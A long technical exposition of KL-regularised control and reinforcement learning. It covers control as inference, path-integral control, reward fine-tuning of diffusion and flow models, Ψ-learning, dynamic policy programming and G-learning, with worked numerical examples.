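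The system starts at x₀ and moves to x₁ = x₀ + u + noise, where u is the control and the noise has variance 1. Without control, x₁ has a normal distribution with mean x₀ and variance 1. The cost of ending at x₁ is ½·x₁². The KL solution multiplies the uncontrolled distribution by exp(−½·x₁²) and renormalises, which gives a normal distribution with mean x₀/2 and variance ½. No policy can produce this distribution, because the control only shifts x₁. A fixed u leaves the variance at 1, and a random u can only increase it.

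The optimal control for this small problem, where control costs ½·u², does achieve the mean of x₀/2, but the KL formula predicts the wrong cost. Starting from x₀ = 0, it gives an optimal cost of ½·log 2, about 0.35, while the best real policy does nothing and has an expected cost of 0.5. Over several steps, such errors can affect the choice of action, because each decision relies on the predicted costs of later states. Rawlik and colleagues therefore minimise a divergence over entire trajectories, and only among policies that the system can execute, rather than matching the KL solution's transitions as closely as possible one step at a time. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* likewise states that one cannot in general solve the discrete-time problem exactly for the policy.

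The objection does not apply to a language model writing on its own, because each token leads with certainty to a different next state. Any distribution over tokens is therefore a distribution over next states, and vice versa, so an assumption that is unrealistic for most robots holds exactly here. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, a study of planning in the brain, makes the same assumption about mazes, where each action leads to exactly one neighbouring position.

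### Control as inference

The tilted distribution has the form of a Bayesian posterior, and Kappen and colleagues extend this to control over time. They multiply each trajectory's probability under the passive dynamics by exp(−C), where C is the total state cost along the trajectory. A controller's expected total cost, including the cost of control, then equals the KL divergence from its distribution over trajectories to this reweighted, unnormalised one. Minimising the expected total cost is therefore the same problem as computing a posterior over trajectories, and z acts as a backward message in probabilistic inference, carrying information from later steps to earlier ones.

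The main benefit is being able to use approximate inference methods when the state has many interacting parts. Kappen and colleagues demonstrate this with blocks stacked around a ring, where each move shifts one block to a neighbouring position. Exact inference needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for four blocks, six positions and eleven steps. The cluster variation method, an approximation, found a correct plan in every trial with a fixed goal, and Kappen and colleagues also applied it to 40 blocks on eight positions over 80 steps. In a task that moved a tower to the opposite side of a four-position ring, the optimal controller moved the first block left or right with equal probability, since both directions were equally good.

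Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, presents the same idea in reinforcement learning terms. Levine gives each time step its own copy of the yes-or-no variable O from the Bayesian reading. "Yes" means that the step was optimal, and its probability is exp(r(s_t, a_t)). Finding a policy then means inferring which actions are probable in a state, given that all the remaining steps are optimal. Levine starts from a uniform prior over actions, which turns the KL penalty into a bonus for entropy, or randomness. Adding log p(a|s) to the reward accounts for any other prior.

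When each action has only one possible outcome, this question has the right answer. The logarithms of the backward messages satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

and V is the soft maximum of Q, exactly as in KL-control. Watson, Abdulsamad and Peters (2019), in *Stochastic Optimal Control as Approximate Input Inference*, find a similar agreement in robotics: for deterministic systems with linearised dynamics, inferring the control inputs yields the controller that the entropy-regularised objective would give. With random outcomes, the inference equation becomes

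Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

where the average is over the possible next states. A policy that maximises expected reward with the same penalty should use r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] instead. The logarithm of an average exponential is at least as large as the average, and one very good outcome can dominate it even when that outcome is unlikely.

For example, suppose a safe action earns 1 for certain, while a gamble earns 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and β = 1. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, but its value under inference is log(0.1·e⁵ + 0.9), or 2.76. The policy conditioned on success therefore gambles 85% of the time, while the correct tilted policy gambles 38% of the time.

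| Policy | Chance of gambling | Expected reward | Objective with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Conditioned on success | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Correct optimum | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The conditioned policy does worse than no training at all on the objective it was supposed to maximise, because conditioning on success changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as of actions. Given that a gamble ended in success, the chance that it paid out is 94%, and the policy is computed as if gambles always had that chance of paying out. Levine describes the mistake as assuming that the agent can influence the dynamics. He corrects it by holding the transition probabilities fixed at their true values and letting only the policy vary. This is variational inference restricted to distributions with the true dynamics, and it restores the average of V(s′).

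Rawlik and colleagues (2012) prove that if the uncorrected version is repeated, with each posterior policy used as the next prior, the policies converge to the minimum of a risk-sensitive objective, −β·log E[exp(−C/β)], where C is the total cost. This objective rewards variation in the outcome and approaches ordinary expected cost as β grows. In the example, the gamble's apparent value falls from 2.76 at β = 1 to 0.63 at β = 10. In *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) make the attitude to risk adjustable by replacing KL with the Rényi divergences, a one-parameter family that includes KL, and the resulting problems remain linearly solvable.

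None of this affects a language model that answers a fixed prompt by itself, because its transitions are deterministic. It can matter in longer interactions. If a trainer keeps whole conversations with probability proportional to exp(reward/β) and trains on them, the kept set over-represents conversations in which the user happened to ask for something easy or the search tool returned a good page. The model then learns to make moves that work well when the replies are favourable, even though it cannot count on getting such replies.

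### Continuous time and path integrals

Kappen had reached a similar linear equation by another route in 2005, for systems that move continuously. In one dimension, such a system follows

dx = f(x, t)·dt + u·dt + dξ

where f is the uncontrolled drift, u is the control and dξ is Gaussian noise with variance ν·dt. Over a short interval dt, the controlled and uncontrolled systems have normal distributions with the same variance and with means that differ by u·dt. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is half the squared difference of their means divided by the variance, which here is u²·dt/(2ν). By the chain rule, these contributions add up over time:

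KL(controlled paths || uncontrolled paths) = E[ ∫ u²/(2ν) dt ]

The divergence between paths is thus a quadratic control cost, which engineers have long used to represent energy or effort. With ν = 1, a constant push of 0.5 over four units of time gives a divergence of half a nat. The optimal control is u* = ν·∂log z/∂x, a push towards states of higher desirability. Here z is again an average over uncontrolled behaviour, but over continuous paths. This average is the path integral that gives the method its name.

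The counterexample with the Gaussian step no longer holds in continuous time. The KL formula underestimated the cost by about 0.153 in one large step. If we divide the same noise into 100 small steps, and assume that the future cost curves upwards at the same rate throughout, the underestimates add up to only about 0.0025. They vanish as the number of steps goes to infinity. Rawlik and colleagues therefore direct their objection at discrete time.

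Todorov shows that in continuous time the equation becomes linear only if the noise and the controls act in the same directions and the cost of control in each direction is inversely related to the noise there. A designer can scale all control costs together through β, but cannot separately lower the cost in a direction where the system has little noise. This restriction is artificial for a vehicle, whose fuel costs are unrelated to gusts of wind. Path-integral methods have nonetheless worked on real machines, and Kappen and colleagues cite a walking robot dog as an example.

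### Fine-tuning diffusion and flow models

In image generators, the designer can choose the noise. A diffusion model begins with an image of pure Gaussian noise, x₀, and removes the noise in many small random steps until it reaches a finished image, x₁. A flow model follows a deterministic path from noise to image, but the designer can add noise to its steps and correct the drift to keep the distribution of generated images the same. In both cases, the pre-trained generator supplies the uncontrolled dynamics. Fine-tuning adds a control to its drift, a reward model scores the finished image, and the penalty is β times the path divergence.

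The optimal control tilts each path by exp(r(x₁)/β), but it does so separately for each starting point. The fine-tuned model still draws x₀ from the same Gaussian distribution as before, and this creates a bias. For a given x₀, the probability of a final image is

p(x₁|x₀)·exp(r(x₁)/β) / z(x₀)

and z(x₀) differs between starting points. After averaging over x₀, the final images no longer follow the tilted distribution p(x₁)·exp(r(x₁)/β)/Z. Since z(x₀) = exp(V(x₀)/β), specialists call this the initial value function bias.

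The two-token tree shows how large the effect can be. If the first token stands for the starting noise, the controller cannot change it, and B comes up 10% of the time. The controller still raises the chance of A after B to 0.881, but the probability of "BA" is only 0.088, down from 0.280. In the extreme case of a deterministic flow, the starting noise completely determines the image, so exp(r(x₁)/β) and z(x₀) cancel and the penalised optimum is the original model. The divergence u²/(2ν) leads to the same conclusion, since it is infinite for any nonzero control u when the noise ν is zero.

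In *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024), Uehara and colleagues removed the bias by also changing the starting distribution. They train a second model to draw x₀ with probability proportional to p(x₀)·z(x₀), which corresponds to raising B from 0.1 to 0.318 in the tree. The optimum of the combined system is the tilted distribution, but the second model requires extra training.

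In *Adjoint Matching*, also from 2024, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead use a "memoryless" noise schedule, which means that the starting point has no influence on the finished image. Because x₁ is then independent of x₀, z(x₀) is the average of exp(r(x₁)/β) over all the images the model can produce, whatever x₀ is. This average is the constant Z, so the bias disappears. For a flow model trained on straight lines between noise and image, with time t running from 0 to 1, their schedule has variance 2(1 − t)/t per unit of time. This is 18 at t = 0.1, 2 at the midpoint and about 0.22 at t = 0.9, so heavy early noise erases the starting point, then fades as the image takes shape. The schedule is necessary only during fine-tuning, and afterwards the model can generate images with less noise or none.

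Under a memoryless schedule, the optimal policy changes the probability of each path by a factor that depends only on the final image. The divergence between the path distributions then equals the divergence between the image distributions, which is presumably what a trainer wants to penalise. For other controls, the path divergence is at least as large as the image divergence, because different path distributions can produce the same distribution of images.

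*Adjoint Matching* turns the control problem into a regression. It generates an image with the current model, computes the gradient of the reward with respect to that image, and carries the gradient backwards along the path using the dynamics of the original model. The network then learns to predict the control that this gradient implies at each point of the path. The reward must be differentiable, so the algorithm can use a neural reward model but not a program that counts objects. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report that the method improved on earlier ones in realism, agreement with prompts and scores from reward models not used in training, while the images remained diverse.

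*Adjoint Sampling* (Havens et al., 2025) applies the same regression to molecules. It starts from a simple random process instead of a pre-trained model and uses the negative of a molecule's energy as the reward, so the tilted distribution is the physical distribution over the molecule's shapes. The method can reuse each energy calculation for many training updates, which matters because accurate calculations take a lot of computation.

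*Flow-GRPO* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, removes the need for a differentiable reward. It adds noise to a flow model's steps, generates several images for each prompt and applies a policy gradient that compares each image's reward with those of the others in its group. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. The method raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers and positions, and from 59% to 92% on rendering written text. In both cases the training reward measured the same ability as the test, so the gains are better evidence of effective optimisation than of general improvement in the images.

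## Ψ-learning: a prior that is updated at every step

In KL-control, the reference policy stays fixed and the penalty for leaving it is part of the objective. Ψ-learning, which Rawlik and colleagues proposed in their 2010 report and developed in their 2012 paper, uses the same mathematics to find the policy with the lowest expected cost, excluding any KL penalty. The reference policy, or prior, at each step is the policy from the previous step, so the KL divergence only keeps each change to the policy small.

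### One state, many steps

A problem with a single decision shows the effect of moving the prior. Each step maximises expected reward minus β·KL(π||π_k), where π_k is the current policy. The solution is the tilted distribution, so π_{k+1} is proportional to π_k·exp(r/β). These factors multiply from step to step, and after k steps

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a)·exp(k·r(a)/β)

Suppose action A has an initial probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, action B has an initial probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and β = 1. Each step then multiplies the odds of B against A by e.

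| Steps | Probability of B, moving prior | Probability of B, fixed prior | KL from previous policy, nats | KL from π_0, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.23 | 0.0003 | 2.30 |

No single step moves the policy by more than about 0.12 nats, but its total divergence from the initial policy approaches log 10, or 2.30 nats, the divergence of a policy that always picks B. With a fixed prior, solving the problem again always gives B a probability of 0.23.

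The formula also shows that k steps at a given β lead to the same policy as one step from π_0 at β/k. With a moving prior, β therefore affects how fast the policy converges but not its limit. π_0 affects that limit only through which actions it gives zero probability and the relative probabilities it gives to tied best actions, as it does under a fixed prior when β approaches zero. If π_0 were a pre-trained language model, enough steps would turn it into a pure reward maximiser.

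Stopping early would preserve more of the original prior. If the updates are exact and treat whole completions as actions, stopping after k steps gives the tilted distribution for β/k. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with early stopping, and this result may help explain why. Sequence Tutor later kept the Ψ function but used the fixed pre-trained model as the prior.

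### Why the expected cost never rises

Rawlik and colleagues reach their iteration from the Bayesian view of control. They first show that the original control problem is equivalent to finding the deterministic policy whose trajectories have the smallest KL divergence from a posterior with a uniform prior over actions. This is exact but no easier to solve. Allowing random policies makes the minimisation tractable, but one minimisation no longer gives the optimum, so they repeat it with each new policy as the next prior:

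π_{k+1} = the policy π that minimises E_π[total cost] + β·KL(π||π_k)

The divergence here is between distributions over whole trajectories, both with the true dynamics.

To see that expected cost never rises, consider keeping the current policy. Its divergence from itself is zero, so its score is just its own expected cost. The minimiser scores at least as well, which means that

E_{π_{k+1}}[total cost] + β·KL(π_{k+1}||π_k) ≤ E_{π_k}[total cost]

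Each step therefore lowers expected cost by at least β times the divergence of the new policy from the old one. (Some terms in the 2010 proof have the wrong sign, but the argument still holds once they are corrected.) The proof requires only that the new policy score no worse than the old one, so it also covers searches over a restricted set of policies, such as those that change the policy at a single time step, as long as the set includes the current policy.

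Even if the cost never rises, it could settle above the minimum. In 2010, Rawlik and colleagues only conjectured that the iteration reaches an optimal policy. They also expected the final policy to be uniform over the optimal actions, but this is not true in general. If actions A and B have the same cost and start with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the updates leave those probabilities unchanged.

In 2012, Rawlik and colleagues proved that the expected cost converges to its minimum if the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Their proof implies that, after N steps, the expected cost exceeds that of any comparison policy π̂ by at most β·KL(π̂||π_0)/N. For the policy that always picks B in the example, this bound is 0.46 after five steps, while the actual excess is 0.06. If π_0 rarely takes a good action, convergence is therefore slower, but the result is the same.

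### The Ψ function and its update

In a problem with many states, each step requires solving a soft Bellman equation with π_k as the prior. With β = 1, as in the 2010 report, the solution is

Ψ_{k+1}(s, a) = log π_k(a|s) − cost(s, a) + γ·E[ Ψ̄_{k+1}(s′) ]

Ψ̄_{k+1}(s) = log Σ_a exp( Ψ_{k+1}(s, a) )

π_{k+1}(a|s) = exp( Ψ_{k+1}(s, a) − Ψ̄_{k+1}(s) )

Ψ is an action value that includes the log-probability of the prior, and the softmax of Ψ is the new policy. When episodes have a fixed length, one backward pass computes Ψ. Otherwise, Ψ_{k+1} appears on both sides of the first equation, and every step of the search would need an inner loop to solve for it.

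Rawlik and colleagues avoid the inner loop by putting the old Ψ̄_k on the right-hand side, which amounts to assuming that the old policy takes over after one action. They justify this as a particular schedule of updates to individual time steps, in problems of growing length. Since log π_k(a|s) equals Ψ_k(s, a) − Ψ̄_k(s), the rule becomes

Ψ_{k+1}(s, a) = Ψ_k(s, a) − Ψ̄_k(s) − cost(s, a) + γ·E[ Ψ̄_k(s′) ]

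The program needs no separate copy of the prior. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities either, because it can replace the expectation with one observed transition:

Ψ(s, a) ← Ψ(s, a) + γ·Ψ̄(s′) − Ψ̄(s) − cost

This is Ψ-learning. The 2012 version multiplies the change by a learning rate, although Rawlik and colleagues found in 2010 that a decaying rate made little difference.

The update is off-policy for much the same reason as in Q-learning. The cost and the next state depend on s and a, whichever policy chose a, and the program computes Ψ̄(s) and Ψ̄(s′) from its own stored values. The update does not use the probability with which the data-collecting policy chose a. That policy can be uniformly random, as long as it keeps trying every action.

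The Ψ-learning update subtracts the value of the state, Ψ̄(s), where Q-learning subtracts the old Q(s, a). In Q-learning, the expected change is zero for every action once Q(s, a) is correct. In Ψ-learning, once Ψ̄ is close to the optimal value V∗, each update changes Ψ(s, a) by about Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s) on average. This change is zero for the best action and negative for every other action, so the Ψ of an action that is worse by 0.5 falls by about 0.5 per update, towards minus infinity. In the one-state example, Ψ for action A is −0.11 after one step, −1.96 after five and −6.80 after ten, while Ψ for B approaches its reward of 1.

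The policy can become deterministic only if Ψ for every inferior action goes to minus infinity, since exp(Ψ − Ψ̄) is otherwise positive. The drawback is that Ψ for an inferior action doesn't converge to an estimate of that action's value. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, add that early noise can wrongly penalise a good action, and the algorithm must then unlearn the penalty.

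### Grid world and cart-pole

Rawlik and colleagues first tested Ψ-learning against Q-learning in a grid world with obstacles. Every step outside the target square carried a penalty of 1, and a move succeeded with probability 0.8. Both algorithms learned from randomly chosen moves. The researchers tuned the decay of Q-learning's learning rate by hand and measured the largest error in the estimated state values as a fraction of the largest true value.

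Over ten trials, both algorithms ended with the same error, but Ψ-learning consistently needed fewer samples to reach it. A variant that chose its moves using the current Ψ learned even faster. The published curves cover a single representative grid, so they show that the method works but not how large its advantage usually is.

The other test was cart-pole, in which a controller pushes a cart to balance a pole hinged to it. The force can take any value, so the sum inside Ψ̄ becomes an integral. Least-squares Ψ-learning represents Ψ as a weighted sum of fixed functions and makes it quadratic in the force. The integral then has an exact solution, and the policy is a normal distribution. The algorithm computes the updated values for a batch of samples, then fits the weights to them by least squares.

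In the 2010 experiment, the pole's dynamics were linear and the costs quadratic, so Rawlik and colleagues could compute the optimal controller for comparison. The algorithm started from a policy that could not keep the pole up, stabilised the pole after about 600 to 700 episodes and came close to the optimal controller. The researchers had to add a fixed amount of randomness to the forces during training because the updates tended to become numerically unstable once the policy began to converge.

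The 2012 experiment used nonlinear dynamics, and Ψ-learning found a stabilising policy within 400 episodes. Expected cost fell from around 300,000 to 239. Policy gradient methods did not reliably learn from the same uninformed start, so Rawlik and colleagues started the episodic natural actor-critic, a strong policy gradient method, from the policies Ψ-learning had found after 400 episodes. Ψ-learning still improved faster from there and reached a lower cost. This comparison is a fair test of fine-tuning from a working controller, but it covers only one small control task.

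### Dynamic policy programming

Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010) independently derived nearly the same algorithm in *Dynamic Policy Programming*. Rawlik and colleagues released their report after learning of this work, and wrote in 2012 that the update equations coincide. Azar and colleagues start from a KL-penalised Bellman equation, replace the baseline policy with each new solution, and merge the policy and value updates into a single loop. For their proofs, they replace the log-sum-exp Ψ̄(s) with the average of Ψ(s, a) under the current policy. At β = 1, the two differ by the policy's entropy, which goes to zero as the policy becomes deterministic.

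Their main theorem bounds the loss from following the policy π_k instead of an optimal one. For every state and action, the loss is at most

2γ·(4·V_max + β·log L) / ( (1 − γ)²·(k + 1) )

where V_max is the largest possible size of the return and L is the number of actions. The loss therefore goes to zero at least as fast as 1/k. If every state has a single best action, Azar and colleagues also prove that Ψ converges to V∗ for that action and to minus infinity for the rest, as Rawlik and colleagues had expected. With exact updates, ordinary value iteration converges faster, with errors shrinking as γ^k, so a gradual search has a cost when there is no noise.

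The advantage appears when each update contains an error. In standard approximate value iteration, the limiting loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the size of the largest recurring error. Azar and colleagues prove the same bound for dynamic policy programming, with the average error in place of the largest. Independent errors with a mean of zero cancel in the average, so the sampled version converges to the optimal policy with probability 1. This result assumes a simulator that can generate a next state for every state and action at every iteration. Systematic errors, such as those of a network that cannot represent the true values, do not cancel.

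Azar and colleagues tested the sampled version on three simulated problems of about 2,500 states each, with γ = 0.995 and equal computing time for each algorithm. The table gives the final loss, averaged over 50 runs.

| Algorithm | Chain of states | Combination lock | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic policy programming | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Q-learning, best learning rate tested | 4.08 | 18.18 | 1.46 |
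| Q-learning, learning rate 1/(k+1) | 138.01 | 195.74 | 25.92 |
| Value iteration on an estimated model | 16.60 | 69.33 | 5.67 |

The theorem's bound is far too loose to predict these results. With γ = 0.995 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is still about 640 after 100,000 exact iterations, which is more than the largest possible loss of 400. Q-learning's results depend heavily on its learning rate, a parameter that dynamic policy programming doesn't need.

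For these runs, Azar and colleagues also set β to zero, which replaces the softmax with a maximum. The updates remain gradual because Ψ still accumulates over the iterations. The good results therefore seem to come from this accumulation and not from the randomness of the policies.

### Averaging the estimates

Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, explain this effect for value iteration with a KL penalty towards the previous policy. If q_k is the estimate of the action values at step k, each new policy is proportional to π_k·exp(q_k/β). Substituting the earlier steps gives

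π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_0(a|s)·exp( [ q_0(s, a) + … + q_k(s, a) ] / β )

The policy depends on the sum of all estimates so far, which is equivalent to using their average with a penalty coefficient that shrinks at every step. Suppose one action is better than another by 0.1, and each estimate of the difference has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single estimate has the wrong sign 46% of the time, while the average of 1,000 estimates has the wrong sign less than 0.1% of the time.

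The sum also distinguishes the moving prior from a fixed prior whose penalty weakens over time. With a fixed prior and a coefficient of β/k, the exponent is k·q_k/β, which multiplies the latest estimate and its noise by k. The two procedures agree in the noiseless one-state example because every estimate is the same. With noise or many states they generally differ, and Fox and colleagues describe them as following different paths from a random policy to a deterministic one.

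Vieillard and colleagues also improve the bound's dependence on the discount factor γ, from 1/(1 − γ)² to 1/(1 − γ). The quantity 1/(1 − γ) measures how many steps ahead matter. At γ = 0.99, the bound contains a factor of 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

### Mirror descent and trust regions

The exponential update above is also a form of mirror descent, a method from optimisation theory, with KL as the measure of distance. Mirror descent generalises gradient descent, in which each step improves a linear approximation of the objective while staying close to the current point in Euclidean distance. Mirror descent allows other measures of distance. *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (2024) describes a family of algorithms that apply it to policies. Each algorithm improves the policy with a penalty on its distance from the previous policy, and approaches ordinary policy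 iteration as the penalty shrinks.

Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, study mirror descent value iteration, which combines this KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They prove that, given a simulator and a high enough required accuracy, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is close to the smallest any algorithm could guarantee. According to *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025), the approach has worked well with discrete actions, but with continuous actions it did not surpass a method that uses only the entropy bonus. The paper proposes a modified version for continuous actions and reports significantly better results.

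Trust-region methods replace the penalty with a limit on how far the policy may move in one update. According to Fox and colleagues, relative entropy policy search (Peters and colleagues, 2010) requires each new policy to stay within a small KL divergence of the data generated by the previous one. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the average divergence KL(π_k||π_{k+1}) over the visited states. Ψ-learning uses the reverse order, but the two divergences are nearly equal for small steps. For example, both are 0.0050 nats when two probabilities change from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.45.

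PPO, a simplified successor to TRPO, removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value under the policy that generated the samples. That policy acts as a moving prior, which limits each update without fixing where training ends up, whereas the usual RLHF penalty towards the frozen original model changes the end point. The distinction is less sharp when training periodically resets the reference to the current model, because each reset lets the policy move further from the original.

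## G-learning: a fixed prior that corrects biased value estimates

G-learning penalises divergence from a fixed prior and weakens the penalty as data accumulate. Fox and colleagues designed it to correct Q-learning's overestimation of the value of the best available action when the data are noisy.

### Why the best-looking estimate is too good

Fox and colleagues work with costs, so the best action is the one with the lowest value. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0, and a learner's estimate for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two averages −0.5, because it is +1 only when both estimates are +1, a quarter of the time, and −1 otherwise. Economists call this bias the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

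Q-learning takes such a minimum in every update, so the optimistic bias in a state's value passes to the states that lead to it. A plain average over the actions would give the correct answer of 0 in this example, but it would be too pessimistic if one action really were worse. G-learning uses a soft minimum, which lies between the minimum and the average. With a uniform prior and an inverse temperature of 1, the soft minimum is +1 or −1 when the estimates agree and −0.43 when they differ, for an overall average of −0.22.

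The bias does not always harm the learned policy. If one action is much better than another, noise rarely reverses their order, and if they are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one reduces the return only slightly. Most of the damage occurs when the gap between their values is about as large as the noise. But overestimates can also spread from one region to another and make a clearly bad action look good because it leads to overestimated states. Exploration can correct some of this, since a learner that follows its own estimates will visit the overestimated states and gather data that lower their values.

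### The G function and its update

With rewards in place of costs, and with β as the penalty coefficient (the inverse of the β in Fox and colleagues' paper), their free energy, the expected cost plus the penalty, becomes a value with the opposite sign:

V_π(s) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · ( r_t − β·log[ π(a_t|s_t) / p(a_t|s_t) ] ) | s_0 = s ]

The G function is the value of taking action a first and following π afterwards:

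G_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[ V_π(s′) ]

It leaves out the penalty for the current action, which is already given. That penalty enters when the policy makes the choice:

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)·[ G_π(s, a) − β·log( π(a|s) / p(a|s) ) ]

For given G values, this is the one-step KL-regularised objective, so the best choice is again a tilted prior. Fox and colleagues call it the soft-greedy policy:

π(a|s) = p(a|s)·exp( G(s, a)/β ) / Σ_a′ p(a′|s)·exp( G(s, a′)/β )

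Its value is β times the logarithm of the denominator. Putting that value into the definition of G gives a discounted soft Bellman equation, and a single observed transition can stand in for the expectation. With learning rate η, the update is

G(s, a) ← G(s, a) + η·[ r + γ·β·log Σ_a′ p(a′|s′)·exp( G(s′, a′)/β ) − G(s, a) ]

Like Q-learning and Ψ-learning, G-learning is off-policy. It becomes ordinary Q-learning as β approaches zero, and it learns the value of following the prior as β approaches infinity.

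Like Q-learning, G-learning subtracts the old value of the same action in its update, so its table keeps a finite, usable estimate even for bad actions, unlike Ψ-learning's.

### Why the estimates converge

If two tables of G values differ by at most d in any entry, their soft maxima for any state also differ by at most d. This is because raising every entry for a state by d raises the soft maximum by exactly d, since the prior's probabilities sum to 1, and lowering an entry never raises the soft maximum. An exact update multiplies the next state's value by γ, so the updated tables differ by at most γ·d.

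If one of these tables is the solution, which exact updates leave unchanged, then each exact update of the whole table multiplies the other table's error by at most γ. At γ = 0.95, 90 such updates reduce the error to at most 1% of its original size. In practice, each update changes one entry using one random transition, but the sampling error has a mean of zero. Standard theorems then guarantee convergence with probability 1, under the same conditions on visits and learning rates as for Q-learning.

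With a fixed β, G-learning converges to the solution of the penalised problem. For a uniform prior over L actions, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) bounds the gap between this solution's value and the unpenalised optimum by β·log L/(1 − γ). With nine actions and γ = 0.95, the bound is about 44β, so G-learning has to reduce β to nearly zero to reach the unpenalised optimum.

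### Scheduling the penalty

Fox and colleagues set β = 1/(k·t) after t updates, where k is a constant. Early on, when the estimates are too noisy to identify the best action, the updates lean towards the average under the prior. Later updates approach Q-learning. They chose k by trying several values in short preliminary runs. A schedule based on the recent size of the update errors gave similar results.

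They also argue that some schedule for β adds no bias. Suppose action A has a true value of 0, action B has a true value of −1, and each estimate is too high or too low by 1 with equal chance. The true maximum is 0, but the maximum of the two estimates averages 0.25 and their mean averages −0.5. The soft maximum moves continuously between these two as β changes, so it must be correct on average at some β, here about 0.39. If more data reduce the errors to ±0.6, the unbiased β falls to about 0.07.

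This argument shows that a suitable β exists but gives no practical way to find it. Calculating β requires the true values and the distribution of the errors, which the learner does not have, and β may need to differ between states and between updates. The argument also assumes that the current estimates are unbiased, so it only shows how to avoid adding bias. Existing bias fades only through discounting.

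Fox, in *Toward Provably Unbiased Temporal-Difference Value Estimation* (2019), later found an explicit formula for two actions. If the estimated difference between them has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the unbiased coefficient is

β = σ² / (2·|μ|)

For example, if the difference is 1, a variance of 2 requires β = 1 and a variance of 0.2 requires β = 0.1. Since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the formula supports Fox and colleagues' choice of schedule. However, it applies to a different update, which averages the action values under the softmax policy instead of taking the log-sum-exp, and it requires the true difference μ. In a small grid-world test, estimating μ and σ² during learning worked better than using half or double the resulting 1/β. The test started from the optimal values plus noise, a much better starting point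 than a real learner would have.

### Grid world and cliff tests

Fox and colleagues ran their main tests on an 8 by 8 grid with walls. The agent could stay put or try to move in any of eight directions, and then often slid to a neighbouring square. Each algorithm made 250,000 updates on randomly chosen states and actions, with γ = 0.95, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. The table lists the costs in the three versions of the grid and in a separate cliff task, along with the final β implied by the published values of k.

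| Task | Mean cost per step | Standard deviation | β after 250,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed costs | 1 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Grid, noisy costs | 1 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Grid, random mean costs | between 1 and 3 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Cliff | 1, or 5 for a fall | 0 | 4 |

In the two grids with noisy costs, G-learning beat Q-learning, Ψ-learning and two other modifications of Q-learning on all three measures: average bias, average absolute error in the state values, and the extra cost of following the learned policy. Fox and colleagues do not claim the same result for fixed costs. They say the differences are statistically significant, but their plots omit confidence intervals.

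Learning only the value of the uniform prior, without improving on it, also beat Q-learning at first in every grid, but got worse as the estimates settled on the value of moving at random. This supports the explanation that Q-learning wastes early updates on choices it has to undo, and G-learning gains by postponing those choices.

In the cliff task, the agent walks from one corner of a grid to another, past a row of cliff squares. Stepping onto one sends it back to the start with a penalty of 5. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time and otherwise follows its current estimates. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge, so the agent keeps falling off when it moves at random. Expected SARSA, an on-policy method, accounts for the random moves and learns to stay away from the edge. G-learning stayed away even more reliably, although it is off-policy.

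The KL penalty explains this behaviour. Beside the edge, a safe policy must rule out one of the four moves, which means a KL divergence from the uniform prior of at least log(4/3), or 0.29 nats, at every step. Further away, a random move does little harm, so the policy can stay close to the prior. The detour is therefore the better route while β is large. At the final β of 4, the KL penalty for ruling out the downward move still equals the penalty for about 1.2 ordinary steps, so the experiment covers only the strongly penalised phase. With a small enough β, G-learning should return to the edge, as Q-learning does.

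All these tests used a uniform prior, so they don't show whether an informative prior would help. Fox and colleagues argue that a prior could make moves into walls unlikely without forbidding them, and warn that a wrong prior could slow learning.

### How strong is the case against Ψ-learning?

G-learning did better in the noisy grids. This is consistent with Fox and colleagues' objection that Ψ-learning has to unlearn early mistakes, but the comparison changed several things at once.

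One of them was the penalty coefficient. Fox and colleagues tuned its schedule for each task in G-learning, but the version of Ψ-learning they tested has no coefficient, which is equivalent to β = 1. In the grid with a standard deviation of 4, a first cost that is one standard deviation too high then reduces an action's odds by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With β = 10, the factor would be only 1.5. Ψ-learning can include a coefficient, as the closely related dynamic policy programming does.

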